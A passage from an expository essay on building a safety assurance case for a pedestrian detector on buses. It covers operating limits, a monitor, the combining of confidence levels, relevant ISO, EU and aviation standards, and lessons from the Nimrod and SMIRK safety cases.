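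The delay gives the European standards bodies time to finish their work. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that authorities will presume that a system complies with the Act if it follows the published standards. Those standards could therefore determine how much a benchmark score counts for. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies written at the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing compliance with Article 15. But they also warn of misaligned incentives, gamed results and tests that don't measure what they are meant to. If a standard accepted a corruption score as sufficient evidence of robustness, it would give legal weight to the inference that Reynolds criticises.

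ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, is closer to what the bus company needs. It concerns hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a working camera system can't interpret a scene. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers first test the known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause harm. In the bus example, the tests of known scenarios provide evidence about r_m, the miss rate in modelled conditions, and the search provides evidence about u · r_u, the misses from unmodelled conditions. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks, which vehicle makers handle under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

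ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the vehicle safety standards to AI components. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, so it too is mainly about unintended failures. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define a model's operating conditions and show that the model performs stably within them. The guidance has separate objectives for information security. The agency published a proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

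A company that has met the safety requirements in any of these documents still has to deal with attacks separately.

### The completed case for the buses

Based on its evidence, the bus company could replace its original claim with a narrower one:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the detector and its monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians on the listed routes, at up to 50 km/h, in daylight, dusk, rain and fog with at least 100 metres of visibility. A miss is an encounter in which the detector does not report the pedestrian and the monitor does not warn the driver in time. Separate miss-rate limits apply to children and wheelchair users. The claim does not cover deliberate attacks.

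The operating limits and the monitor both make the claim easier to meet. In the earlier example, a million encounters produced about 50 misses in modelled conditions and 200 in unmodelled ones. If the limits removed half of those 200 and the monitor gave a timely warning for 75% of the rest, about 25 misses in unmodelled conditions would remain without a timely warning.

| Measures in place | Modelled misses | Unmodelled misses | Total per million |
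|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Operating limits | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Monitor | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 25 | 75 |

With both measures, the total is below the limit of 100. But the total in the last row depends on the assumption that the monitor works equally well in the remaining conditions, which is the kind of join that Reynolds warns about. Suppose the operating limits exclude mainly dense fog, which the monitor recognises easily. The monitor might have caught all 100 misses in dense fog and only 50 of the other 100. Its success rate would be 75% overall but only 50% without the dense fog, and the total would be 100, no better than with the monitor alone. The company should therefore measure the monitor's success within the final operating limits.

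The confidence levels must also be combined. Suppose the claim depends on three measured quantities: the modelled miss rate, the number of unmodelled misses and the share of these that the monitor catches. If the company has 95% confidence in the limit it sets on each, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep that chance to 5%, it can allow each limit a 1.67% chance of error. Supporting a modelled miss rate of 1 in 20,000 would then take about 82,000 encounters without a miss, compared with about 60,000 at 95% confidence.

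The table sets out the completed case. Approval here means permission to use the detector on buses with passengers.

| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | What the corruption score contributes | What would withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses use the detector only within its operating limits | Tests of the visibility sensor and fallback, plus journey records | A first idea of where performance falls as fog thickens | The detector stays on when visibility is below 100 m |
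| It misses at most 1 in 20,000 pedestrians in modelled conditions | A road trial with independently checked encounters | Help in choosing which detectors to try | New results defeat this limit |
| Children and wheelchair users are within their own limits | Results for each group, with extra filming of small groups | Nothing, unless testers report it by group | New results defeat either group's limit |
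| Unmodelled conditions cause few misses | Unfamiliar scenes chosen by outsiders, and records of surprises on the road | Weak support, especially if the training data included similar images | Repeated misses with the same unforeseen cause |
| The monitor warns the driver in time | Staged failures, timed on a moving bus | Degraded images for early tests | Late warnings, or drivers who ignore them |
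| Attackers have little opportunity or motive | A review of access, and attempted attacks on a closed road | Nothing | Somebody sells or publishes a pattern that hides people |
| The installed version is the tested one | Version records, and a repeat test on stored encounters | A quick check for large changes after an update | An update that nobody has tested |

The corruption score helps with several rows but is not enough for any of them.

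The company also needs a fallback for when a bus leaves its operating limits. If visibility drops below 100 metres, the system could alert the driver that pedestrian detection is off, and the driver could slow down enough to stop within the distance they can see. Encounters with pedestrians in thicker fog would no longer count against the claim, but those pedestrians could still be hit, so the company must show separately that the slower bus is safe without the detector. Otherwise it could meet its target by switching the detector off whenever detection is difficult.

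### Whether the paperwork changes the decision

Critics object that people often write assurance cases after the important decision has been made. The developers want to sell the system and the managers have announced a date, so the writers look for evidence that supports the expected answer, and a long document can make a weak decision look careful.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. He attributed this partly to a widespread assumption that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway, which had turned preparing the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

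Reynolds accepts a version of the objection. Someone can fill in every field of a form even if the evidence is poor, and can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. The bus company could narrow its claim this way by dropping every condition in which the detector did badly. Narrowing a claim is sometimes right, and operating limits depend on it. But if the company tests 20 conditions and removes the five worst, some of the remaining 15 will look good by luck. The company should test the narrower claim on new encounters and check that the detector is still useful when limited to the remaining conditions.

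SMIRK's safety case contains a mismatch that independent testing and formal inspections of the requirements did not prevent. One written requirement is that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the system must not miss a pedestrian more than once. The results table allows violations in 3% of sequences instead of 1%. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of sequences violated the requirement, so SMIRK met the limit in the table but not the one in the written requirement. One of the numbers may be a misprint, but the safety case concludes that SMIRK met every requirement.

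The same example supports a reply to the critics. Borg and colleagues published the requirements, the results and the argument, so any reader can find the discrepancy and work out what it affects. If they had reported only that SMIRK was 94.4% accurate within 80 metres, the decision would have rested on the same judgements, but nobody outside the project could have checked them or noticed the discrepancy.

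Reynolds recommends writing down what would support or defeat a claim before looking at the final results. For the buses, the company should write the last column of the table before the trial starts. It can also pay an outside team to look for reasons the claim is false, and reward the team for finding them. These precautions make it harder to fit the argument to a decision already made, but they don't make the people involved impartial.

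There is little direct evidence that such arguments improve decisions. Reynolds proposes a study that would compare how often evaluators detect failures and revise their claims with and without an explicit check of the joins. Until someone runs that study, the company can at least check whether any trial result could have stopped the buses from using the detector. If none could, the case had no influence on the decision. The person who can withdraw approval should therefore not answer to the managers who want the system in service.
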